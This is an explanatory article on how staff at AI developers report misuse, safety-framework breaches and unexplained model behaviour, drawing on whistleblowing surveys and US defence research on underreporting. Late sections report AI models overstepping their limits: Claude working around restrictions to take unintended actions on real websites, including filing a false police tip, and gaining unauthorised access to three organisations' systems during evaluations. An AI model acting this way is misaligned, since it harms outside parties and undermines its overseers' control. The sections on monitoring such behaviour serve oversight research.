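# Internal reporting of suspected misuse and safety violations at AI developers

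## What internal reporting at an AI developer covers

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI train large AI models, use them in their own work and sell access to them. People who work there sometimes see something that looks wrong, such as a customer asking a model for help with a crime or a colleague skipping a required approval. Internal reporting means raising suspected misuse, a broken rule or an unexplained event with someone inside the company who has the authority to act on it. The report can be a message to a manager or an anonymous entry on a compliance hotline.

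Public evidence about how internal reporting works at AI developers is limited. Most of it comes from the companies' published policies and from cases reported in the press, which tend to be those where something had already gone badly.

### What staff notice

Customers are the most obvious source of misuse, meaning the use of an AI system to cause harm or break the developer's rules. In September 2025 more than 30 current and former xAI workers who reviewed and labelled conversations with the company's chatbot, Grok, told reporters that they had seen users ask for child sexual abuse material and that Grok had sometimes produced it. The case appears in *Anonymous Sources*, a collection from the AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who raise concerns about AI. AIWI adds that in 2024 xAI filed no reports with the US centre that collects information on such material,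 while other companies filed 67,000 AI-related reports.

A developer's own staff can also misuse a model or their access to it. In May 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt (the instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation) to promote the "white genocide" conspiracy theory. Users could see Grok's strange answers, but only someone with access to xAI's systems could see who had edited the prompt.

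A breach of a company's safety framework, its published rules for severe risks, may leave no trace in a product. In the closest example in AIWI's collection, Microsoft tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in India without the safety committee's approval. This broke an approval rule rather than a framework, but required approvals make up a large part of frameworks.

Lastly, staff see models do things that nobody expected or can explain. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that it gave some employees limited access to a model trained for very long tasks, and they saw failures that none of its pre-deployment tests had caught. The company suspended access and built new tests from what it had learned.

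One event can fall under several of these headings. If a researcher switches off a monitor to finish an experiment and the model then behaves oddly, the security staff, the people in charge of the safety framework and the model's research team all have reason to know about it. Each may assume that one of the others already knows.

### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks deal with the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a model that its makers can no longer control. They usually pair capability thresholds with safeguards, so that once tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company is supposed to have certain protections in place before it goes further. Under its version, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, the first of its models to reach that level. According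 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then needed stronger safeguards before it could go ahead.

Only some parts of a framework are commitments that can be breached. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out the policy, must approve each one. It also contains goals for better safeguards that Anthropic expressly does not treat as hard commitments, and recommendations for the whole industry that the company cannot promise to follow alone. An employee would therefore be reporting a breach if a Risk Report went out without both approvals,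 but not if the company missed one of its safeguard goals.

In addition to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI keeps a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers, among other things, the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently, so OpenAI's staff can check what they have seen against both documents.

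The policies also change. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Someone who suspects a breach may first have to find out which version was in force at the time.

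### Who sees what inside the company

Trust and safety reviewers examine conversations and accounts flagged by automated filters or users, so they are usually the first to see customer misuse. Researchers see training runs and test results, including those of unannounced models. Security staff see who opened which files and systems, and can also see the activity of people who make reports. In February 2026, a source told *The Information* that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and had used it to work out who could have leaked information to the press. Managers see some of this directly but depend a good deal on what their staff choose to tell them.

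Executives and directors mostly work from documents that others have drafted. At Anthropic, internal experts write the Risk Report and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, then send it with the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. Anthropic has also committed to giving the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out something important. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which advises on whether risks are acceptable, and a board committee on safety and security.

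The people who can stop a release depend on others for most of what they know about it, and a researcher with a worrying test result can rarely stop anything alone.

### What only insiders can see

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Ordinary customers get access only in the last stage, but employees may already have been using the model for their own work. A model in internal use can damage the company's own systems or, if it gets past its restrictions, someone else's. Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that many catastrophic risks could emerge long before the public gets access.

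Published reports only partly close this gap. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis of an internally deployed model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic should have made that determination sooner. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal use only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets round human oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommended whistleblower protection as one remedy.

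*Call on AI companies*, which asks developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, argues that employees are often the first people placed to spot a danger and potentially the only ones. "Only" is a little strong, because Anthropic has said that it will show outside reviewers a nearly complete Risk Report in some circumstances, and outsiders may notice if a model attacks their computers. Still, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who warned that the gap between the power of AI and human control was widening dangerously fast, and their warning concerned models that the public had never used.

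### The path of a report

A report goes through eight steps: noticing, judging, telling, passing on, triage, investigation, decision and feedback. It can get lost at any of them.

Problems can be hard to notice. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts from its cybersecurity evaluations, found signs that Claude models might have reached the internet, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. The earliest incidents dated from April. Employees are only one means of detection. OpenAI also lists automated monitoring, user complaints, and notices from regulators or the press.

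Whoever notices something then has to judge what it is. Suppose a reviewer sees a customer ask several odd questions about chemistry. If the reviewer takes them for a student's homework and closes the file, there will be no report. If the questions look serious, the reviewer has to tell someone, but may not do so because they are unsure, afraid, or don't know whom to tell.

Internal reports often go first to a manager who cannot resolve them and has to pass them on. Former employees of X and xAI told the *Washington Post* that safety teams had "repeatedly warned management" that the companies' AI tools could be used to make child sexual abuse material. According to AIWI, nobody acted on the safety team's concerns. The managers may not have passed the warnings on, or someone more senior may have received them and decided to do nothing. These failures need different fixes, but it is hard to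 tell from outside which one occurred.

Triage is the first sorting of a report, which determines whether anyone investigates it and who does. A report with too little detail can end at this stage. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that the company may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague. Investigators then gather logs and documents and talk to the people involved. They can fail because the logs no longer exist, or because nobody on the team understands the model well enough to interpret them. After that, someone with authority decides whether to close a customer's account, discipline a colleague, pause a model or take no action. A report may fail at this stage if acting on it would go against that person's interests.

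Feedback means telling an employee who reported a concern what came of it. An employee who hears nothing cannot tell whether the problem was quietly fixed or nobody read the report, and may stay silent next time or take the concern outside the company.

### Internal reporting and external whistleblowing

Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger, either within the organisation or externally to a regulator, the press or the public. Internal reporting overlaps with whistleblowing but also includes more routine matters. For example, an engineer who tells the team that a model has given a baffling answer is making an internal report, but few people would call that whistleblowing.

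Reporting channels differ in what the recipient can do and what the reporter risks. A colleague with the right authority can read the logs and shut off a model within hours. A journalist can do neither, but is independent of the chief executive. A regulator may be able to demand documents if it knows there is something to ask for. Reporting outside the company also raises questions about trade secrets and the agreements the employee has signed. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts how, after a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on AI risk.

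In the Transformer article, a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers observes that they usually raise a concern informally more than once. Almost all of them then try an official channel without success before they approach the media or legislators. However, a reporter is unlikely to meet the people whose employers listened.

AIWI searched for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies. It found more than 70 and kept those that concerned AI safety risks or frontier AI companies. By March 2026 it had published 22 of them in *AI and tech whistleblowers stories*, with the whistleblower named in six and anonymous in 16. It worked from public sources and asked the whistleblowers to check their own stories, though not all replied. It did not ask the companies for their side.

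AIWI's finding is that most of the named people raised the concern internally first. Its case table bears this out for four of the six:

- Jack Poulson spent about a month seeking answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China, then resigned.
- Timnit Gebru, also at Google, raised concerns about the risks of language models.
- Shane Jones warned Microsoft about violent and sexual pictures from its image generator.
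- Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla.

AIWI lists the other two, Frances Haugen of Facebook and the group around the 2024 open letter, as external only. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, AIWI's announcement, nevertheless states that internal channels came first in all six cases. Four of six is the safer figure, and those four do not include the one named case involving OpenAI.

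The 16 anonymous cases are less informative on this point. AIWI drew them from 30 it tracked between March 2025 and February 2026, and classes all of them as external. It says that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in every case, but most of its summaries describe no attempt to use them. Some of the sources, including a former Pentagon contracting official and federal employees who had learned of the government's use of Grok, could not have used an AI developer's internal channels.

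A larger limitation is that the collection includes only cases that became public. It leaves out problems that developers fixed after an internal report and concerns that employees never voiced. AIWI's count is therefore evidence about people who eventually went outside the company, and it cannot show how often internal reporting works.

Evidence from other industries has the same weakness but helps a little. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault. Half made their first report internally, while at least 83% made their last one to an outside party. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample leans towards famous and successful cases, but they cite an earlier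 study without the bias towards fame that found the same shift from internal to external reporting. The shift therefore looks fairly well supported. The share of people who first report internally is much less certain, since the figures of half and two-thirds both come from small collections of well-known cases.

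## The difference between a violation and an irregularity

A violation is conduct that breaks an identifiable law, company policy or published safety commitment. An irregularity is something unexpected or unexplained that the observer cannot tie to a broken rule and that may be harmless. "Irregularity" is a working term here, not an established one. An engineer who copies a model to a private laptop against company policy has committed a violation. A test score that jumps overnight for no known reason is an irregularity, and the cause could be anything from a software bug to leaked test questions.

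The same event can be a violation or an irregularity, depending on what the observer knows. Someone who sees a colleague open a restricted folder at midnight has seen an irregularity. A security officer who can look up the colleague's permissions may find that the access was a violation or that it was authorized.

Evidence from US defence agencies suggests that staff will report clear violations but keep irregularities to themselves. The distinction matters because early warnings are mostly irregularities, so a company that hears only about violations will often learn of problems late. *Turning a Blind Eye to Spies* (Harper's, 1994) published extracts from a leaked government report in which convicted spies discussed clues their colleagues could have noticed. Several said nobody saw how stressed or depressed they were. Others said the signs were obvious but supervisors or colleagues dismissed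 them. However, spies have a motive to spread the blame, and most people under stress never betray anyone.

### A duty to report almost everything

The fullest study of the problem is *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003), from PERSEREC, a personnel security research centre within the US Department of Defense. It examines why people with security clearances so rarely reported their colleagues when the rules required it. Its subject is espionage and its evidence is more than 20 years old, but staff at AI developers face a similar choice about whether to report a colleague.

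The department had required supervisors to report since at least 1979 and coworkers since 1987. Coworkers had to pass on information "with potentially serious security significance" about anyone with access to secrets. Under a 1995 presidential order, they were also expected to report anything that raised doubts about whether a colleague should keep a clearance. Officials judged clearances under 13 headings, some of which concerned broken rules, such as security violations and criminal conduct, while others covered drinking, debt, sexual behaviour and emotional disorders. The duty to report therefore covered many irregularities as well as violations, and employees had little help in telling which irregularities mattered.

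It produced very few reports. Wood and Marshall-Mies cite a review of 4,721 files from the periodic re-examination of cleared staff at four agencies. Even when questioned directly, coworkers gave investigators relevant information in only 1–3% of cases, and supervisors in 2–5%. Ex-spouses, whom investigators seldom interviewed, gave relevant information in 16–29% of cases. In a separate study of 864 cases in which people lost their clearances, coworkers supplied about 1% or less of the damaging information.

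None of these figures is a reporting rate, because nobody knew how much the coworkers had seen, and many may have had nothing to report. But a 1985 government commission on defence security found that in virtually every recent espionage case, a commander or supervisor had known of conduct that might have affected the spy's access.

### Two views of why people stay quiet

Two scholars reviewed the research literature for the project and disagreed about how much reporting would improve with better rules. Robert Giacalone drew on related subjects such as whistleblowing and referrals to employee assistance programmes, which help staff with personal problems. He found that people report more when they know what should be reported, consider it serious, trust their managers and expect the benefits to outweigh the costs. He thought that reports about security would be rarer still, because anyone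 can see how alcoholism harms the drinker, but its link to national security needs explaining. Giacalone recommended clearer rules and training with concrete examples, and expected them to help slightly.

Theodore Sarbin doubted that clarity could overcome the lesson, learned from childhood, that informing on one's peers is wrong. He argued that ordinary civility discourages people from reporting someone's drinking or spending, even in offices where colleagues hardly know each other. He also attacked the reasoning behind the duty to report, which assumed that bad conduct in one part of life revealed a flawed character that might lead to spying. Research since the 1920s had repeatedly contradicted this, showing that people who behave badly in one situation may behave well in another.

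If Sarbin is right, an employee who doesn't report a colleague's drinking may be judging the evidence correctly as well as being loyal. In that case, clearer instructions would not help much, and the employer would do better to ask employees to report less.

### What staff said they would report

Wood and Marshall-Mies next interviewed 45 security and management staff at 20 federal agencies, ten of them in the defence department. The interviewees agreed that most reports came from people reporting themselves, with fewer from supervisors and hardly any from coworkers. More than half the agencies had hotlines, but staff rarely if ever used them for security matters. Training covered the general duty to report but seldom explained which behaviours to report or what would happen to the people involved.

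The researchers held six focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 coworkers at two military installations and one intelligence agency. The supervisors fully accepted that they had to report conduct directly linked to security, and gave examples such as security violations, foreign contacts and unexplained wealth. They were much less willing to report drinking, marital trouble or mental illness, and preferred to deal with these themselves. One supervisor guessed that for every drinking or emotional problem that was reported, there were 100 that nobody reported.

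The coworkers drew a similar line. One ranked security breaches first, then habits such as gambling that might expose someone to blackmail, then private matters. This person would report a private matter only if they had worked with the colleague, knew the behaviour was linked to security and could prove it, which is a very high standard for an early warning. Others asked for the boundary to be written down, and a supervisor suggested sorting behaviours into red, yellow and green.

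One participant had told officials during an interview that she was worried about a woman she worked with and did not think the woman should hold a clearance. The officials dismissed her concern, and not long afterwards the woman had a complete nervous breakdown. The participant had found it very hard to speak up and said she would think two or three times before doing so again. The breakdown does not prove that the woman was a danger to security, but the story suggests that officials can dismiss an irregularity even when someone overcomes the reluctance to report it.

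### Pollard and Whitworth

Two spy cases in the study show how differently colleagues can respond to what they see. Jonathan Pollard, a US naval intelligence analyst, spied for Israel. His supervisor caught him lying about his dealings with another agency and noticed that his work was late. Pollard also requested so many Top Secret documents that they became a burden on the clerk who logged them. The supervisor thought Pollard was a bad employee and decided to get rid of him, but did not suspect a security problem. That changed when a coworker reported seeing Pollard leave the building on a Friday afternoon with a package of Top Secret material and get into a car with his wife. Investigators then confirmed that he had been removing large quantities of secret documents.

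The supervisor had several irregularities, each with an ordinary explanation, while the coworker had something close to a violation. This fits the pattern from the focus groups well.

The case of Jerry Whitworth, a member of the John Walker spy ring in the US Navy, fits the distinction between a violation and an irregularity badly. His colleagues saw him monitor and copy a sensitive communications line without authorisation. They also saw classified papers in his personal locker and knew that he took classified material home. These were all violations. Nobody reported them before his arrest because his colleagues assumed he was only trying to keep up with his work.

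Whitworth's case suggests that an observer asks at least two questions: whether someone broke a rule, and whether anything bad lies behind it. A clear rule lets the observer answer the first question but not the second.

### How far to trust the finding

The focus groups show what people said they would do. Security contacts at each site chose whom to invite, and those who came were volunteers, so they may have cared more about security than their colleagues did. It is also easier to tell a researcher that one would report a spy than to report a colleague. Wood and Marshall-Mies had no precise reporting rates to check the answers against, because none of the agencies kept data on how staff used the reporting channels.

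The closest substitute in their study is an anonymous 1992 survey in which the US Merit Systems Protection Board asked federal employees what wrongdoing they had seen in the past year and whether they had reported it. Of the 13,432 respondents, 491 had seen one of four kinds of illegal or improper activity.

| What the employees saw | Number who saw it | Share of them who reported it |
|---|---|---|
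| Someone exploiting a government post for private gain | 281 | 35% |
| Stealing government belongings | 140 | 37% |
| Stealing government money | 47 | 53% |
| Bribes or kickbacks | 23 | 78% |

All four are violations, or close to it, yet most people who saw the two most common kinds did not report them. Reporting rose with the seriousness of the offence. The figure for bribes is based on only 23 people, but the general pattern is what one would expect from Whitworth's case. People do not report everything they know is against the rules, and they are more likely to report what they consider serious.

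In a later PERSEREC study, *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) took events already in government databases, such as arrests and positive drug tests, and looked for them in the system where security officials should have recorded them. Between 65% and 99% were missing, depending on the kind of event and the matching method. The figure was 91–98% for positive drug tests and 66–73% for criminal investigations.

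These events were serious and required little interpretation, but the result does not prove that people fail to report clear breaches. Someone in government already knew about every event, and the researchers counted official records, not conversations between colleagues and supervisors. They also accepted a match only if an official had filed the incident under a suitable heading and within a set period, which may have excluded some real matches. The gap does show that an event being unambiguous is not enough to ensure that the people who need to know about it are told.

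### A short list of things to report

Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended that the defence department keep the duty to report and attach a short list of behaviours to it. The list would contain only serious threats to national security, with examples of each, and ordinary employees would review a draft. It would leave out drinking, debt and similar problems, which people were not going to report anyway. Supervisors would instead refer staff with those problems to help. The researchers also wanted the department to protect reporters' identities, acknowledge their reports and start collecting the missing data.

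PERSEREC went on to write such a list. A follow-up by Wood, Crawford and Lang, *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, compared government policies and looked for overlaps and conflicts. According to PERSEREC's *Past Achievements*, members of several counterintelligence agencies edited the list, and the department attached it to its instruction on counterintelligence reporting. PERSEREC also turned it into a brochure. A guide called CORE (Counterintelligence Reporting Essentials) presents the behaviours to supervisors and coworkers. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia* describes them as serious and requiring "little or no speculation".

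In 2011 the Department of Defense replaced the instruction with a directive, *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)*, whose list may differ from the original. The directive has 24 items on foreign intelligence and further lists on terrorism and computer systems. Many of the items describe plain violations. Staff must report anyone who copies classified material without authorisation, keeps it at home or asks a colleague to certify that documents were destroyed when the colleague did not see it happen. This list was not in force when Whitworth was spying, but it covers much of his behaviour.

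The directive also keeps some irregularities but is more lenient about failures to report them. The department can punish people who fail to report any of the first 22 items. The last two, odd foreign trips and unexplained wealth, are still reportable, but failing to report them cannot be the sole ground for punishment. This seems a sensible compromise, because it asks people to report doubtful signs without penalising those who misjudge them. But the department did not apply it consistently. "Unwarranted work outside of normal duty hours" and requests for information that make someone suspicious are both among the first 22 items, even though they depend heavily on the observer's opinion.

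Critics have made two objections to the lists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Defense Employees Told to Report Suspicious Activities* argues that the directive in effect makes millions of employees into counterintelligence agents or informants. An article on insider threats at HSToday, a homeland security news site, questions whether even the clearest items are clear. CORE asks people to report a colleague who removes classified material "without appropriate authorization". In a shared office where people have different permissions and duties, a coworker often cannot know whether the colleague had authorisation, and may look like the bigger security risk if they watch closely enough to find out.

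The same article discusses a training example in which a coworker shows off an expensive watch and becomes uncomfortable when asked how he could afford it. To draw any conclusion from this, an observer would have to know what the watch cost and that it was not a gift. Vague reports like this waste investigators' time and can harm innocent people, so a longer list of things to report does not always improve safety.

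An employer can also spare staff from judging how serious an incident is before they report it. Under State Department (2000) rules, any failure to safeguard classified material is a "security incident". A specialist office then decides whether it was an "infraction", with no actual or possible compromise of information, or a more serious "violation". Both would count as violations in the sense used here, and employees still have to recognise that something has gone wrong.

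### When a doubtful sign is worth reporting

A simple calculation shows why an employer and an employee can look at the same sign and reasonably disagree about whether to report it. Let p be the probability that the matter is real. Let B be the benefit of reporting a real problem and C the cost of a needless report, and give silence a value of zero. A report then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

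p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a true report benefits the company by 100 and a needless one harms it by 1, perhaps by taking up a few hours of someone's time. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1%. If an employee gains little when the report is right and suffers some embarrassment when it is wrong, so that B and C are both 1, the employee's threshold is 50%.

A sign with between a 1% and 50% chance of being real is worth reporting for the company but not for the employee. At 5%, reporting has an expected value of about +4 to the company and −0.9 to the employee. Most irregularities probably fall in this range, while a plain violation is more likely to be above both thresholds. The employees in the focus groups may have been judging doubtful signs by their own values of B and C, rather than being careless or disloyal.

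The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what different remedies could do.

| Case | B | C | Report when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, strange event with no suspect | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Company, accusation against a named colleague | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| Employee who bears the cost of being wrong | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Employee for whom a mistaken report costs little | 1 | 0.1 | 9% |

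Employees have a much lower threshold for reporting when a mistaken report would do them little harm. Clearer definitions help them estimate p. With a mandatory list, they must report a listed behaviour whether or not they think anything bad lies behind it, which removes the judgement that misled Whitworth's colleagues.

The company's threshold is also higher when a report names someone. Weak evidence should be enough to report an odd log entry, since a needless report wastes only an afternoon. It makes sense to require somewhat stronger evidence for a report about a person, because a needless accusation can hurt their career.

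The formula leaves out at least two things. It treats C as fixed, but at a threshold of 1% the weakest reports would be false 99 times out of 100, and enough of them could overwhelm the people who sort reports, which would raise C and therefore the threshold. It also assumes that a correct report does the employee no harm. If a correct report harms the employee by an amount R, for example by making a manager hostile, the threshold becomes C / (B − R + C). With B and C at 1 and R at 0.5, the employee needs to be 67% sure. Once R is as large as B, anyone who thinks only of their own interests will not report even a plain violation, however certain they are.

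### OpenAI's two categories

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of January 2026 instead separates "Misconduct" from "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct is conduct that breaks the law or company policy or endangers health and safety at work, and it includes intentional violations of AI policies. An AI Safety Concern is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

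If a report to OpenAI contains a credible allegation of Misconduct, an investigation team gathers the facts and tries to determine whether someone broke a rule. If the report raises an AI Safety Concern, the Compliance team and subject experts instead check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and can take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

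Technical irregularities, such as a model behaving strangely, would usually fall under AI Safety Concerns. But OpenAI also puts noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework there, even though breaking a published safety commitment is a violation. An intentional breach of an OpenAI policy on safe development counts as Misconduct. The category can therefore depend on intent, which an observer often cannot see. Suppose an employee finds that a model was released without a required test. This looks like an AI Safety Concern if the team forgot the test and like Misconduct if a manager knowingly skipped it, but the employee cannot tell which happened from the missing result alone.

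Having two routes is useful because many safety questions have no culprit. Two competent researchers may disagree about whether a safeguard is strong enough, and an investigator would find no broken rule. OpenAI argues that such questions need a lot of context and are often best discussed during ordinary research and product work. A review that threatens nobody's job may also attract more reports. The defence employees worried a great deal about ruining a colleague's career, and the threshold for reporting is lower when a mistaken report does little harm.

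The case against the split is strongest for breaches of the framework, because a review of whether the right people made an informed decision can end without anyone deciding whether they broke the company's commitments. Senior staff could have all the relevant information and still break those commitments. OpenAI's description of the review includes no step for turning it into an investigation, although nothing appears to prevent Compliance from opening one.

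OpenAI also gives staff different guidance on when to make the two kinds of report. It asks them to report possible Misconduct even if they are unsure it qualifies, but to raise AI Safety Concerns when discussion and collaboration are not resolving them. Staff may still go to Compliance at any time. They could easily take this to mean that they can report a doubtful sign about a colleague at once, but should first take one about a model to the team that built it. If the aim is to catch dangerous technical problems early, that seems the wrong way round.

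On balance, the lighter review suits irregularities and real disagreements better than suspected framework breaches, where someone ought to establish whether a breach occurred. OpenAI could keep both routes and let Compliance choose between them after receiving a report, much as the State Department's specialist office grades security incidents. Employees would then not need to guess at anyone's intent.

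### The changes to Grok's prompt

The change to Grok's instructions that led to its "white genocide" answers in May 2025 was a fairly clear violation. xAI said publicly that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, in breach of its internal policies. The person had got around the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

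An earlier change is harder to classify. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation, believing it would help. xAI reversed it. If the company already required approval for such edits, this was a violation with a well-meant motive, rather like the one Whitworth's colleagues imagined for him. Otherwise, a colleague who saw the edit would have had only an irregularity to report.

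To users, Grok's odd answers in May were only an irregularity. Even an xAI engineer who found the edit would have needed to know that nobody had approved it to recognise a violation, which is the difficulty HSToday raises about authorisation. A developer can largely remove that difficulty by showing next to every change whether it was approved. The engineer could then see the violation without speculating about a colleague's motives.

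### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers the case. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". In October, Anthropic disclosed the wider problem in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

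A person who knowingly sends the police a false tip may be committing a crime. Here no employee had decided to send one, so there was no colleague to accuse. Someone may have given the model too much access, but an observer who came across the tip would not have known that. The tip was a serious irregularity, and under a policy like OpenAI's it would most naturally count as an AI Safety Concern.

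The people best placed to notice it in July were whoever had given the model the task and anyone who read the transcript. They might not have looked for it. Developers run models on far more tasks than people can review, and a completed web form is easy to miss in a long transcript.

Anthropic was already searching for related problems that month. Its review of cybersecurity evaluations found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, as Anthropic describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the end of July, the reviewers knew that a model under test could affect the outside world. But they were reading cybersecurity transcripts, so they would have found the police tip only if it came from one of those tests or if they had widened the search.

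Automated checks might have missed it too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A model that was already allowed to browse the web and used that access to fill in a form might not have triggered an alert. Anthropic also ran monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations, but these covered models it had not yet released, and Haiku 4.5 had been on sale since October 2025.

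The US defence department's counterintelligence training covers "anomalies", a category close to what this case needed. An anomaly is activity or knowledge outside the norm that suggests a foreign power already knows something it should not. Staff can recognise one without identifying a suspect or a broken rule. An AI developer could similarly tell staff to report anything a model does on an outside website without being asked. Whoever first saw the tip would then have had a reason to report it that day, without having to decide whether anyone was to blame.

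The police had the tip from July, but it was marked as spam, so they had little reason to ask who had sent it.

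## Why staff who notice something stay silent

Most employees say they would report misconduct, but many who see it keep quiet. They may expect nothing to change, fear the consequences, want to protect a colleague, assume someone else has reported it, not know whom to tell, or doubt that what they saw was wrong. These reasons often overlap. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary workplaces and psychology experiments, because few researchers have questioned staff at AI developers.

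### How often people stay silent

Several organisations ask employees whether they saw misconduct in the past year and what they did about it. The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) covers 12,000 employees in 16 countries. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *ECI Announces Publication of the Global Business Ethics Survey® U.S. Trends Report* (2025) covers more than 2,800 in the United States. Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved* covers Gallup's May 2024 survey of 21,543 US employees.

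Two companies that sell compliance products have also published figures. HR Acuity's *Workplace Harassment Hits Near Seven-Year High* (2026) contains the newest, from 2,043 US employees. Ethisphere's *2024 Ethical Culture Report* (2024) contains the largest set, from nearly two million responses across hundreds of organisations.

| Survey and period | Saw misconduct | Share of them who reported it | Share of reporters who said they suffered for it |
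|---|---|---|---|
| HR Acuity, US, 2025 | 55% | 78% | not given |
| Institute of Business Ethics, 16 countries, 2024 | 25% | 64% | 46% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, US, 2023 | 46% | 64% | 49% |
| Ethisphere, worldwide, 2020–2024 | 5–15% | 50% | not given |
| Gallup, US, 2024 | 23% | 43% | not given |

Between about a fifth and a little over half of witnesses stay silent, depending on the survey. The results differ partly because the surveys count different things. HR Acuity included misconduct that people had experienced themselves, while Gallup asked about unethical behaviour by colleagues or managers. Ethisphere's lower figure counts employees who said they had seen misconduct, and its higher one adds those who were unsure or declined to answer.

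Reporting rates show no clear trend. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found that the US rate fell from 75% in 2017 to 64% in 2023. The Institute of Business Ethics found that the rate across the countries it surveyed rose from 57% in 2021 to 64% in 2024.

In Ethisphere's data, 93% of employees said they would report misconduct, but only 50% of those who saw it did. Some probably overestimated their own courage. However, the 93% covers all employees, while the 50% covers only those who saw misconduct. This second group is more likely to work in badly run teams, where reporting is riskier, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that half of them changed their minds.

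### The belief that nothing will change

Even a small risk in making a report is not worth taking if nobody will act on it. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that groups develop this belief together. They used "organisational silence" to mean the widespread withholding of information about problems, and they looked for its causes more in the organisation than in individual timidity. For example, an engineer might raise a problem, hear nothing back and mention this at lunch. Colleagues who have never reported anything could then conclude that reporting is pointless.

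Morrison and Milliken also blamed managers who dislike bad news and assume they know best. In NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from various industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. They found that 85% had at some point felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference.

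In larger surveys, this belief was about as common as fear of retaliation. Among witnesses in Ethisphere's survey who stayed silent, 48% said they had not expected corrective action and 48% said they had feared retaliation. The Institute of Business Ethics found 34% for each, and Gallup found 22% and 20%. Some people may say reporting was pointless because that is less embarrassing than admitting they were afraid.

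People seem more likely to believe that nothing will be done about a report when the situation is real than when it is hypothetical. When Ethisphere asked people why they would be unwilling to report misconduct in the future, only 34% gave this reason. A company that asks its staff only hypothetical questions may therefore underestimate how many of them hold this belief.

### Fear of the consequences

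Employees fear social consequences as well as dismissal. In the 40 interviews, the most common reason for silence was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer and damaging relationships at work. A policy can't easily remove this fear, because it can't stop colleagues from thinking less of someone who speaks up.

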